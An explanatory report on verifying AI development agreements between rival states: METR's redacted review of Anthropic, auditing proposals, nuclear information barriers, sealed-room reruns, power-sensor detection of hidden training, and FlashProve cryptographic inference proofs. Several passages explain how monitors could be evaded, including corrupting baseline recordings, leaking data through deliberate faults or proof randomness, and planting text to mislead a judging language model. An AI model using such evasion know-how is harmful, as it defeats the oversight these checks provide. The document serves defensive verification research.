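In 2018 the European Commission fined Altice, a telecoms company, €124.5 million for acting as the owner of PT Portugal before its purchase was approved. Among other things, Altice had received detailed, commercially sensitive information about PT Portugal without a confidentiality agreement to limit its use. The EU's courts later reduced the fine slightly. In an earlier American case, the Federal Trade Commission took action against the manufacturer Insilco, which had obtained a competitor's customer-by-customer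 prices before buying the business. Both companies failed to keep the information away from their managers. Such cases are weak evidence of how often members of a proper clean team leak information, because an employer who benefits from a leak has no reason to report it.

Cooling-off periods might suit AI better than most industries. Chinese developers are rarely more than a year behind, by Amodei's estimate, so most of the methods an inspector had seen would lose their value before a two-year ban on working for a competitor ended. But the ban would only control where the inspector worked, and a spy could still pass on a method on the first evening of an inspection.

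### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside assessors have also begun to work inside AI companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models for several developers and describes its access to Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 as unprecedented. It doesn't accept payment for this work, although the companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

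METR has worked under several sets of terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it entirely, but did neither.

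By then Anthropic had agreed to deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a METR team "employee-like access" so that outsiders can judge risks without the company having to publish information about its computing power or training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

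METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the team worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

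Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that most of the key evidence is missing. A table in the report lists what METR could and couldn't discuss, though METR notes that some of the missing evidence is hard to describe without revealing it.

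Anthropic removed nothing from the review for which METR saw a single document, and made heavy cuts to the one for which METR saw internal data. Two reviews are too few to establish a rule, but a company probably has less to remove from a review when it has shown the reviewer less material.

### What the redactions cost readers

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see the part of the argument that rests on test scores, which gives a central estimate of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly triple the earlier pace. Brinsa adds that most of these methods fit the data about equally well.

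METR also used other evidence to reach its judgement, including internal measures of progress, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic removed much of this, so readers can't check how strongly the hidden evidence supports a figure near 2, or METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

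METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's report also let readers compare it with the company's public claims, which no outsider could otherwise have done. In August Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa writes that METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

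Legislators have not been able to see the missing evidence. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report, but White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted information could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that information kept from the public could still be shown to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. A government that had joined an AI agreement would have a stronger claim than Byrne's committee to see why inspectors had cleared a rival.

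Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on experts' private judgement. An accountant can keep a client's books secret because other accountants know what a proper audit involves. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so researchers need to see each other's evidence to develop them. This is a strong objection to private judgement about whether a model is safe, but a weaker one for rules about the number of chips or operations, because inspectors could agree in advance how to count them.

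METR's independence also has limits that an international inspectorate could not accept. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A limit on research computing would require that check. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

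Attackers also target assessors who hold secrets. METR (2026) described two incidents it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Proposals for auditors

Two proposals from January 2026 would make such access more regular. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company show some information only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This would combine a clean team with a review room. If something is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could read it and summarize or analyze it. The auditors would then have to trust that system, and a summary can leave out an important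 detail.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators receive full audit reports, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. They would require cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation where needed, so that careless auditors would risk losing the right to work. No such body yet covers the companies that have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

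The proposal sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. Rival states would need something close to the fourth level, because they would be inspecting each other to detect deception.

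Charnock and colleagues focus on practical safeguards. Evaluators would use temporary accounts that expire automatically, and see only the information their role requires. The company would screen evaluators, block wireless connections from outside devices, and log which files evaluators opened and what they did. It could also divide duties so that no single evaluator saw everything.

Charnock and colleagues describe risks that physical security alone would not prevent in a review room for AI. An evaluator who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to deduce parts of its design. One who can retrain the model, or examine the filters that block dangerous requests, may learn how to defeat those filters. Setting careful limits on access also takes staff time, and the researchers warn that some companies may lack people with the right experience. They suggest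 a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything afresh.

### Penalties between rival states

Offline computers and printing limits work the same way in Beijing as in San Francisco, but the penalties that make people respect these rules are harder to reproduce.

| Arrangement | What discourages a leak | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
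| Code review in a lawsuit | A judge can impose costs or punish contempt, and a lawyer can lose the right to practise | No court has power over both governments |
| Software review by a state | The seller can end the reviews, and the state can stop buying | Depends on how much each side values the agreement |
| Merger clean team | Fines, lawsuits and dismissal | No authority can fine both sides |
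| Assessors at AI companies | A breach of contract, and the loss of future access | An inspector's government might protect or reward them |

The Russian reviews of American software are the closest precedent, because the two states were rivals and had no common court. The arrangement worked for a time because the company wanted to sell and Russia wanted to buy. Those motives gave neither side much reason to consider the safety of the American military, which used the same program but was not a party to the deal. An AI agreement would have to give governments themselves a reason to continue the reviews.

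Reciprocity could deter leaks. If American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's sites, either country could suspend the visits after a leak. The threat would be weaker if the theft of an idea went unnoticed, as it often would. It would also be less of a deterrent to the country that was behind, which would have more to gain from stealing and less to lose from retaliation.

Inspectors would be in a harder position than clean-team members. A consultant can refuse a client's request for a forbidden figure and call a lawyer, but an inspector may get such a request from their own intelligence service. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to assist with intelligence work, and American agencies used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq for their own purposes. Under that pressure, a secrecy agreement protects a secret less well than a rule that keeps the inspector from seeing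 all of it. The host could, for example, let each inspector read only a few randomly chosen files of training code. This would limit what an inspector could pass on, but they might miss the file that shows a violation.

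## Can sealed machines examine the weights for the inspectors?

A sealed machine could test secret weights and release only the result. Researchers have built such machines for nuclear warheads, which inspectors also may not look inside. Engineers have tried out several parts of an AI version, mostly on a single chip or a small model, but nobody has combined them into a system that two rival states would trust.

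### A red or green light

When a country agrees to dismantle a warhead, inspectors want to know that the sealed container holds the warhead's plutonium. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies reveal its composition, so a detector could check this, but the host may regard the exact composition as secret. An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspectors. The computer compares the readings with an agreed standard and shows only whether the object passes.

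The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a device from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, counts 98 joint events over six years. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, inspectors would have checked the presence, composition and mass of plutonium, with the measurements taken behind a barrier.

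Political support faded in both countries, but the engineers kept working. A Russian nuclear weapons institute built the final system with American money and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur 2019, *AVNG*). The system tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold.

An American demonstration of a similar machine showed how visitors could gain some confidence in a device they can't see inside. The operators first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible. They then switched on the barrier and measured a component of a real nuclear weapon. Finally, the visiting Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, and the operators measured it again with the barrier on to show that the answer had not changed.

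Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes two battery-powered prototypes made from ordinary electronic components. Both worked in a mock dismantlement in Norway in June 2009, in which radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for plutonium. The device showed a green light if the declared material was present or a red light if there was too little or none, and then deleted its readings.

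A later version measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. It checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) stresses that the device was still a research tool and would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it between measurements, each answer would halve the range in which the secret ratio might lie. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range (1/2¹⁰).

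### Distrust on both sides

The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it. A measure that reassures one side can worry the other. In the Norwegian exercise, the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area, which kept out hidden transmitters but would have given a dishonest host a chance to tamper. A device rigged to always show green gives the same result as a working one when it measures a real warhead.

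The same worry arose in December 2010, when Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the British would not discuss how the warhead container was built. The Norwegians also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and they left without a suitable inspection plan. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process.

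Joint design helps because both sides know what every part should do. Britain and Norway also made the parts interchangeable, so inspectors could ask the host to swap one out before a measurement and then examine it. Suppose the host supplies ten identical parts, and the inspectors choose one to use and dismantle the other nine. If the host has rigged one part, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it and will otherwise find it. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to find at least one.

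This works only if dismantling a part reveals tampering, which is doubtful for computer chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for AI inspections, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. The draft also quotes a review of the nuclear work, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. At a 2011 workshop that Britain and Norway held in London, participants widely accepted that jointly trusted equipment still needed major technological development.

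### Following one request through the system

An AI information barrier would have a harder job than a warhead detector. It would have to rerun parts of a large computation, which takes powerful chips and complicated software, and the rules it checks may change. But AI has the advantage that the host can copy a file exactly and commit to it with a fingerprint, which nobody can do with a warhead.

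*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows a single customer's request through the proposed system:

1. The request enters a group of AI computers over a monitored cable, and the reply leaves the same way. A device on the cable computes fingerprints of all the data that passes.
2. The host and the inspectors both receive the fingerprints. The host keeps the data, along with a declaration of what each stretch of it was.
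3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random.
4. The host enters the matching data into computers in a sealed room at its own site, with the details needed to repeat the work. These computers have no connection to the internet.
5. The computers check the data against the fingerprints, run the declared model on the request again, and compare the new reply with the recorded one. They also check whether the model and its use are permitted.
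6. If the computers agree on a verdict, only that verdict leaves the room.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar check for training, which they call partial re-execution. The host saves the weights at regular intervals. The trusted cluster loads one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy.

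Suppose the host divides a run into 1,000 stretches and fakes 10% of them. A trusted cluster that repeated 30 random stretches would have a 96% chance of repeating at least one fake (1 − 0.9³⁰). But in the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, 30 stretches amount to 27,000 chip-days, and a trusted cluster of 100 chips would need 270 days to repeat them.

Dividing the run into 100,000 stretches would cut this to less than three days with the same chance of detection. But the host would have to save 100,000 copies of the weights, which at 800 GB each would take up 80 million GB. Baker and colleagues also warn that a host might be able to fake training results that pass a simple rerun, so the cluster would need to run additional tests.

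### Whose data and whose machines

Only the host stores the confidential data, so it is responsible for every record. A host that can't produce a chosen record fails the check outright.

Keeping records for years would let inspectors re-examine them with better software, so a cheater could not be sure of escaping detection later. But the host would also be storing customers' conversations for years, and a hacker could steal them.

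The sealed room would contain at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors, and one by a third party. All the sets would do the same work and compare their answers, so nobody would have to trust a rival's chips. But the inspectors' computers would handle the host's secrets, so the host would have to control everything they send out.

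The host would split the light in the outgoing optical fibre and compare the inspectors' message with its own result. It would then retransmit the message with its own equipment to remove any information hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter would let the inspectors confirm that the host had not altered the message. Both sides could examine the splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass.

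A dishonest machine could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the disagreement is a signal. The draft counts this as one bit per fault and proposes a limit on faults. But the choice of which check to disrupt can also carry information. If the room made 1,000 checks a day and the limit was ten faults a year, the faults could carry about 160 bits a year. Leaking a training method described in 300 bytes would then take about 15 years, so a strict limit would probably be enough.

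Baker and colleagues also consider a trusted cluster outside the host's data centre. The inspectors would provide, guard and operate the computers, while the host controlled the surrounding room and searched people as they left. One cluster could serve many data centres, but sending weights to computers run by a foreign government would be a much bigger step for a developer than testing them at home.

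### Why honest reruns can differ

Computers round numbers as they work, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number, and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

AI chips perform huge numbers of such additions. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software, how the operator has divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces. Every later word depends on that one, so two runs can produce very different replies even when the operator is honest.

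Inspectors could accept small differences, but any tolerance lets a dishonest host hide some data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the host instead record everything that affects the rounding. While a model is serving customers, the only such factor that changes is how many requests are processed together, which the host can log as a single number. A prototype reproduced the original arithmetic exactly for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

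The trusted cluster might use different chips from the host's, so that inspectors need not rely on hardware they distrust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the real one, and would be practical only on a very small scale. That might be enough for spot checks. In the earlier example, a machine repeated 1,000 of a data centre's billion daily computations. At 10,000 times the normal cost, those reruns would cost as much as 10 million ordinary computations, or 1% of the data centre's daily work.

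A mismatch does not prove that the host cheated. The cause could be a false declaration, a software fault, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. This matters for deterrence. A state has reason not to cheat when

p × C > G,

where p is the chance that inspectors detect the violation, C is the cost to the state if they do, and G is what it expects to gain. If G is a tenth of C, a detection chance above 10% is enough. But if the state can pass off the evidence as a malfunction, C falls and the inspectors need a much higher p. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

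### Evidence of undeclared work

Reruns can show that declared work was genuine, but the same chips might also have done work that the host never declared. Baker and colleagues compare three technical ways to look for undeclared work. The strengths and unsolved problems in the table come from their comparison, and the last column is an inference from what each method measures.

| Source of evidence | Main strength | Unsolved problems | What a leak could expose |
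|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct view of what chips do | Distrusted suppliers and a poor security record; states may have to replace chips | Weights, code and data |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between computers | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unfinished | Prompts, replies, and weights in transit |
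| Analogue sensors, which measure power use, heat or similar signals | Can work with existing chips | Imprecise; inspectors have to estimate what declared work should look like | When chips train, and perhaps the size of the model |

They add three sources that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Any of the six could in principle verify an agreement alone, but using several makes cheating harder. If three methods each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would detect it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³).

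Designers would give a network tap fixed circuits that can only compute fingerprints of the data, to keep it from leaking the data itself. The host would compute the same fingerprints to check that the tap had sent nothing else. The tap would also need unencrypted data or the decryption key, so a firm might have to give up some protection against theft by others.

Traffic is easier to monitor when a data centre is serving customers, because a group of a few hundred chips can work on its own and exchange mostly text with the outside. During training, far more data flows between groups, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or use much faster taps.

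Sensors expose less, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that coarse measurements could be an advantage between states worried about commercial leaks. But in one demonstration, an AI system used readings such as power, temperature and memory use to distinguish training from inference and to classify models by size. A host might therefore want the readings analysed in the sealed room too.

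Imprecise sensors also become less useful as AI methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, a host that hid 1% of its computing power could do as much with it next year as it could with 6% today.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design for the taps and sensors, to help both sides vet them. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them and take some apart. The inspectors could seal them in tamper-evident cases and check a random sample. High precision might require one device for every AI chip, or millions in all. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

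Inspectors could also check that a chip's memory holds nothing the host hasn't declared. They fill the memory with random data and then ask the chip to return randomly chosen pieces of it. If it does so correctly and fast enough, there was no room for anything else. This reveals nothing about the model, but the working draft estimates that it would take tens of minutes for a group of chips, and hours if their storage drives were included. That is much too slow to meet the target in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, which is to wipe memory every few minutes.

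### Security features inside the chips

Chips with the right features could do much of this work themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could keep a signed record of everything the chip ran. Confidential computing, which some cloud companies offer to protect customers' data, can also combine secrets from two parties. The host encrypts its model, the inspectors encrypt their test, and both give access only to a program they have read in advance. The program runs the test and the chip signs the result, without showing the weights to the inspectors or the questions to the host.

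The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on confidential audits. The pilot is the closest existing match to what an AI inspection would need. But the three partners wanted it to succeed, whereas a rival state might try to break into the chip.

Baker and colleagues expect that it could. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Current versions of the technology are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

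Even if the engineering were perfect, both countries would still have to trust whoever makes the chips. China would have to trust an American designer such as Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese one such as Huawei. Confidential computing is therefore better suited to an audit within one country, or between allies, than to an inspection between rivals.

### Listening to a chip's power supply

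The best recent evidence on sensors comes from measuring the electric current a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recordings of this current while an Nvidia H200 chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on such recordings could tell AI training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families it had not encountered. It did worse at detecting some kinds of hidden training that were missing from its examples.

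Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of hidden training. Inspectors record a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, and software later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip while it was idle, answering requests or training. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows, calculated 25 features of each, and scored how much each window differed from the permitted work. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored too high.

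The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had hidden in five different ways. In a test on a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. Half the alarms came within 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

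That false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the method performs on a working chip, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms while it was answering requests, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even if each of 10,000 chips raised only one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They might reduce this number by combining signals from many chips, but Kimpson did not test that.

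An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The software was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which is investigated but may have an innocent explanation.

The software's accuracy depends on the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the software raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that failure immediately. But if the host trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the software can learn to accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training, and because it raises no alarm on declared work either, the inspectors have no sign that anything is wrong.

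Inspectors can test for corrupt recordings by running known training on the chip and checking that the software flags it. In one silent failure, the software flagged only 0.17% of such training, compared with 100% when it worked properly. The test doesn't expose every corrupt recording, because software that recognises obvious training may miss training that more closely resembles permitted work.

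Kimpson therefore concludes that inspectors must witness the recording under conditions in which the host cannot train models. They would need several sessions, because a check based on one day's recording flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. These sessions would bring people back into the data centre, and the host would have to show them every kind of work it wanted to declare, which could reveal an unreleased product.

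The experiment used a model with 168 million weights, less than a two-thousandth the size of the 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example. The method is promising as an extra check, but nobody has shown that it works on a data centre.

### What engineers have built

| Part of the system | Most advanced test so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear information barriers | Working machines, tested on plutonium | Equipment that rivals trust in a real inspection |
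| Confidential computing | A pilot of AI safety tests | Resistance to a hostile state, and room for the largest models |
| Exact reruns | A prototype with a 4-billion-weight model | Speed, and tests on much larger models |
| Network taps | Routine use in stock exchanges and company networks | A version secure against both the host and the inspectors |
| Power sensors | Recordings from single chips | Tests on large clusters and against a host that adapts |
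| A sealed room shared by rival states | A design on paper | A prototype of the whole system |

The working draft's goal is equipment that states could install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the computers it monitors. The draft leaves basic practical questions open, including how to install the taps securely and how to supply power to the sealed room. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified explanation of the design, also emphasises that many pieces still need extensive work.

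Checking some rules would require judgement as well as arithmetic. To find out whether a company had mislabelled a research job, a machine in the sealed room would have to read the job's code and decide what it was for. One proposed protocol gives this task to a language model that may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, so the code stays secret. But the host could plant text in its files to mislead the model, and if the model cleared the job, the inspectors could not read those files to find out why.

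## Can cryptographic proofs replace access to the weights?

A sealed room works only if both sides trust the computers inside it. With a cryptographic proof, the host computes the proof on its own chips and the inspectors check it on theirs, so they don't need a shared machine. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion weights. It handles only short requests, and proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it.

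### Proving knowledge of a secret number

A commitment must bind the host to one file and hide that file. Most systems use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and finding two files with the same string would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A hash alone does not hide a secret that is easy to guess. If the secret were a whole number from 1 to 100, anyone could hash all 100 candidates and compare the results. The host therefore adds a long random string to the secret before hashing it.

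A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about the secret is true and reveals nothing else. The following example uses a different kind of commitment, because the arithmetic is simpler. The host's secret is 7, and it publishes 13, the remainder from dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 23. It can then prove that it knows the secret:

1. The host picks a new random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
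2. The inspector sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The host works out 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 3. (It can do this because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)
4. The inspector divides 2³ and 16 × 13³ by 23 and checks that the remainders match. Both are 8.

A host that didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 challenges, so it would have a 1 in 11 chance of passing. The inspector learns nothing about the 7, because the host's random number makes every answer from 0 to 10 equally likely. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, but real systems use far larger ones.

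The inspector doesn't have to be present, because the host can derive the challenge by hashing its own first message, which stops the host from choosing a convenient challenge. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check later. A short proof of this kind is called a SNARK, or a zkSNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

### Following a model's arithmetic backwards

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Suppose a tiny layer has four weights (2, 1, 3 and 4), receives the inputs 5 and 6, and produces two outputs:

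2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

To check both outputs at once, the inspector picks random multipliers, say 10 and 7, and computes 10 × 16 + 7 × 39 = 433. The host must reach the same total from the weights. It combines the weights that apply to the first input, 10 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 41, and those that apply to the second, 10 × 1 + 7 × 4 = 38. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 41 × 5 + 38 × 6 = 433. If the inspector chose the multipliers from a large enough range, a misreported output would almost certainly make the totals differ.

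A method called sumcheck then reduces this sum to a single product. The host sends the formula

g(t) = (41 − 3t)(5 + t) = 205 + 26t − 3t²,

in its multiplied-out form. It equals the first term of the sum when t = 0 and the second when t = 1. The inspector checks that g(0) + g(1) = 433 and picks a random t, say 10. Since g(10) = 165, the host now has to justify only two numbers whose product is 165: 11, which comes from the weights, and 15, which comes from the inputs. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

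The host justifies the 11 using its commitment. The 15 depends on the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the process repeats one layer earlier. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that moves the claims backwards in this way from the reply to the prompt, which the checker already knows. In a zero-knowledge system, the host also masks numbers such as the 11, much as it masked the 7 in the first example.

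For steps that are not simple multiplications, such as exponentials, the host proves that each input and output appear together in an agreed table. The method also needs whole numbers, but AI chips normally use a kind of decimal arithmetic with rounding, so the host has to base the proof on an integer version of its model.

### How FlashProve works

Proofs of this kind used to be far too slow for large models. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports a proof that took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, but for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

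Anthropic's system, FlashProve, came out on 2 November 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights Meta has published. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the proof has to cover only those.

| Step | Who does it | How often | Time |
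|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Host | Once for about 16 million requests | 39 minutes |
| Prove a request | Host | For each request it has to prove | About 9 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Check the proof | Inspectors | Once for each proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

These figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The nine seconds is the average time per 1,024-token request, at about 110 tokens a second. FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. It proves a single request at only 17 tokens a second, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

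The commitment lasts for a limited number of requests because each batch of proofs uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Inspectors download 6.5 MB once for each commitment and about 19 MB for each proof. They need neither the weights nor an AI chip, so the dispute over who makes the chips used in a sealed room would not arise.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that before FlashProve, researchers had proved Maverick's output only once, and 1,000 tokens took them 14.3 hours. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast, although the two systems may have used different hardware. Proving still took 72 times as much chip time on average as running Maverick normally on eight H100s, and 94 times as much when the normal system was busiest.

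Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that cryptographic proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, a regulator could check that a provider was serving only approved models. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, or about 750 English words. Many real requests are far longer, especially when a model works on a company's documents or code. The work needed for a proof also grows faster than the length of the request, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

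Solberg points out that by default a proof checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next after the text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Commercial services commonly use random sampling, in which a model picks among several likely tokens, but neither setting covers it. A host could also cut a reply short, and it would still pass.

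The integer version's most likely token also differed from the 16-bit version's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of test text. An honest host that served the 16-bit version would therefore fail some checks. To avoid this, it would have to serve customers the integer version, and Anthropic has not used standard tests to measure how that affects the quality of longer answers.

The proof hides the weights but not the conversation. Anthropic designed FlashProve for customers checking replies they already have. An inspector would have to read the customer's prompt, any hidden instructions the developer had added to it, and the reply. The host could avoid this by having a computer in a sealed room check the proofs and report only whether they passed. That computer could be very simple, since it wouldn't have to run the model.

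### Machine-checked guarantees

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Because its design choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The guarantees are that an honest host can always produce a valid proof, that a dishonest host has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted, and that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

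These guarantees apply to the protocol, but the software could still contain mistakes. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the right guarantees.

FlashProve includes two programs for checking proofs. The slower one is written in Lean, which verifies that the program accepts only statements that the security theorem covers. The faster one is written in C++, and it gave the same result as the Lean program on every test proof. Inspectors could use the C++ program routinely and the Lean program when a result is disputed.

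The software that produces the proofs has no such verification. A bug there shouldn't let a false statement through, because the inspectors' program would reject it, but it could expose the host's weights, because this software does the masking that keeps them secret. An attacker who tampered with the software might also use it to hide stolen data in the random parts of the proofs. A set of 300 proofs comes to 5.6 GB, about 3% of the size of the 200 GB model in the earlier example, although an attacker could use only part of that space. A developer would therefore have to guard the proving software as closely as the weights.

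### Two alternative designs

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the point at which the model stopped. It can handle 16,384 tokens, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version of the model. The largest models Solberg tested had about 32 billion weights.

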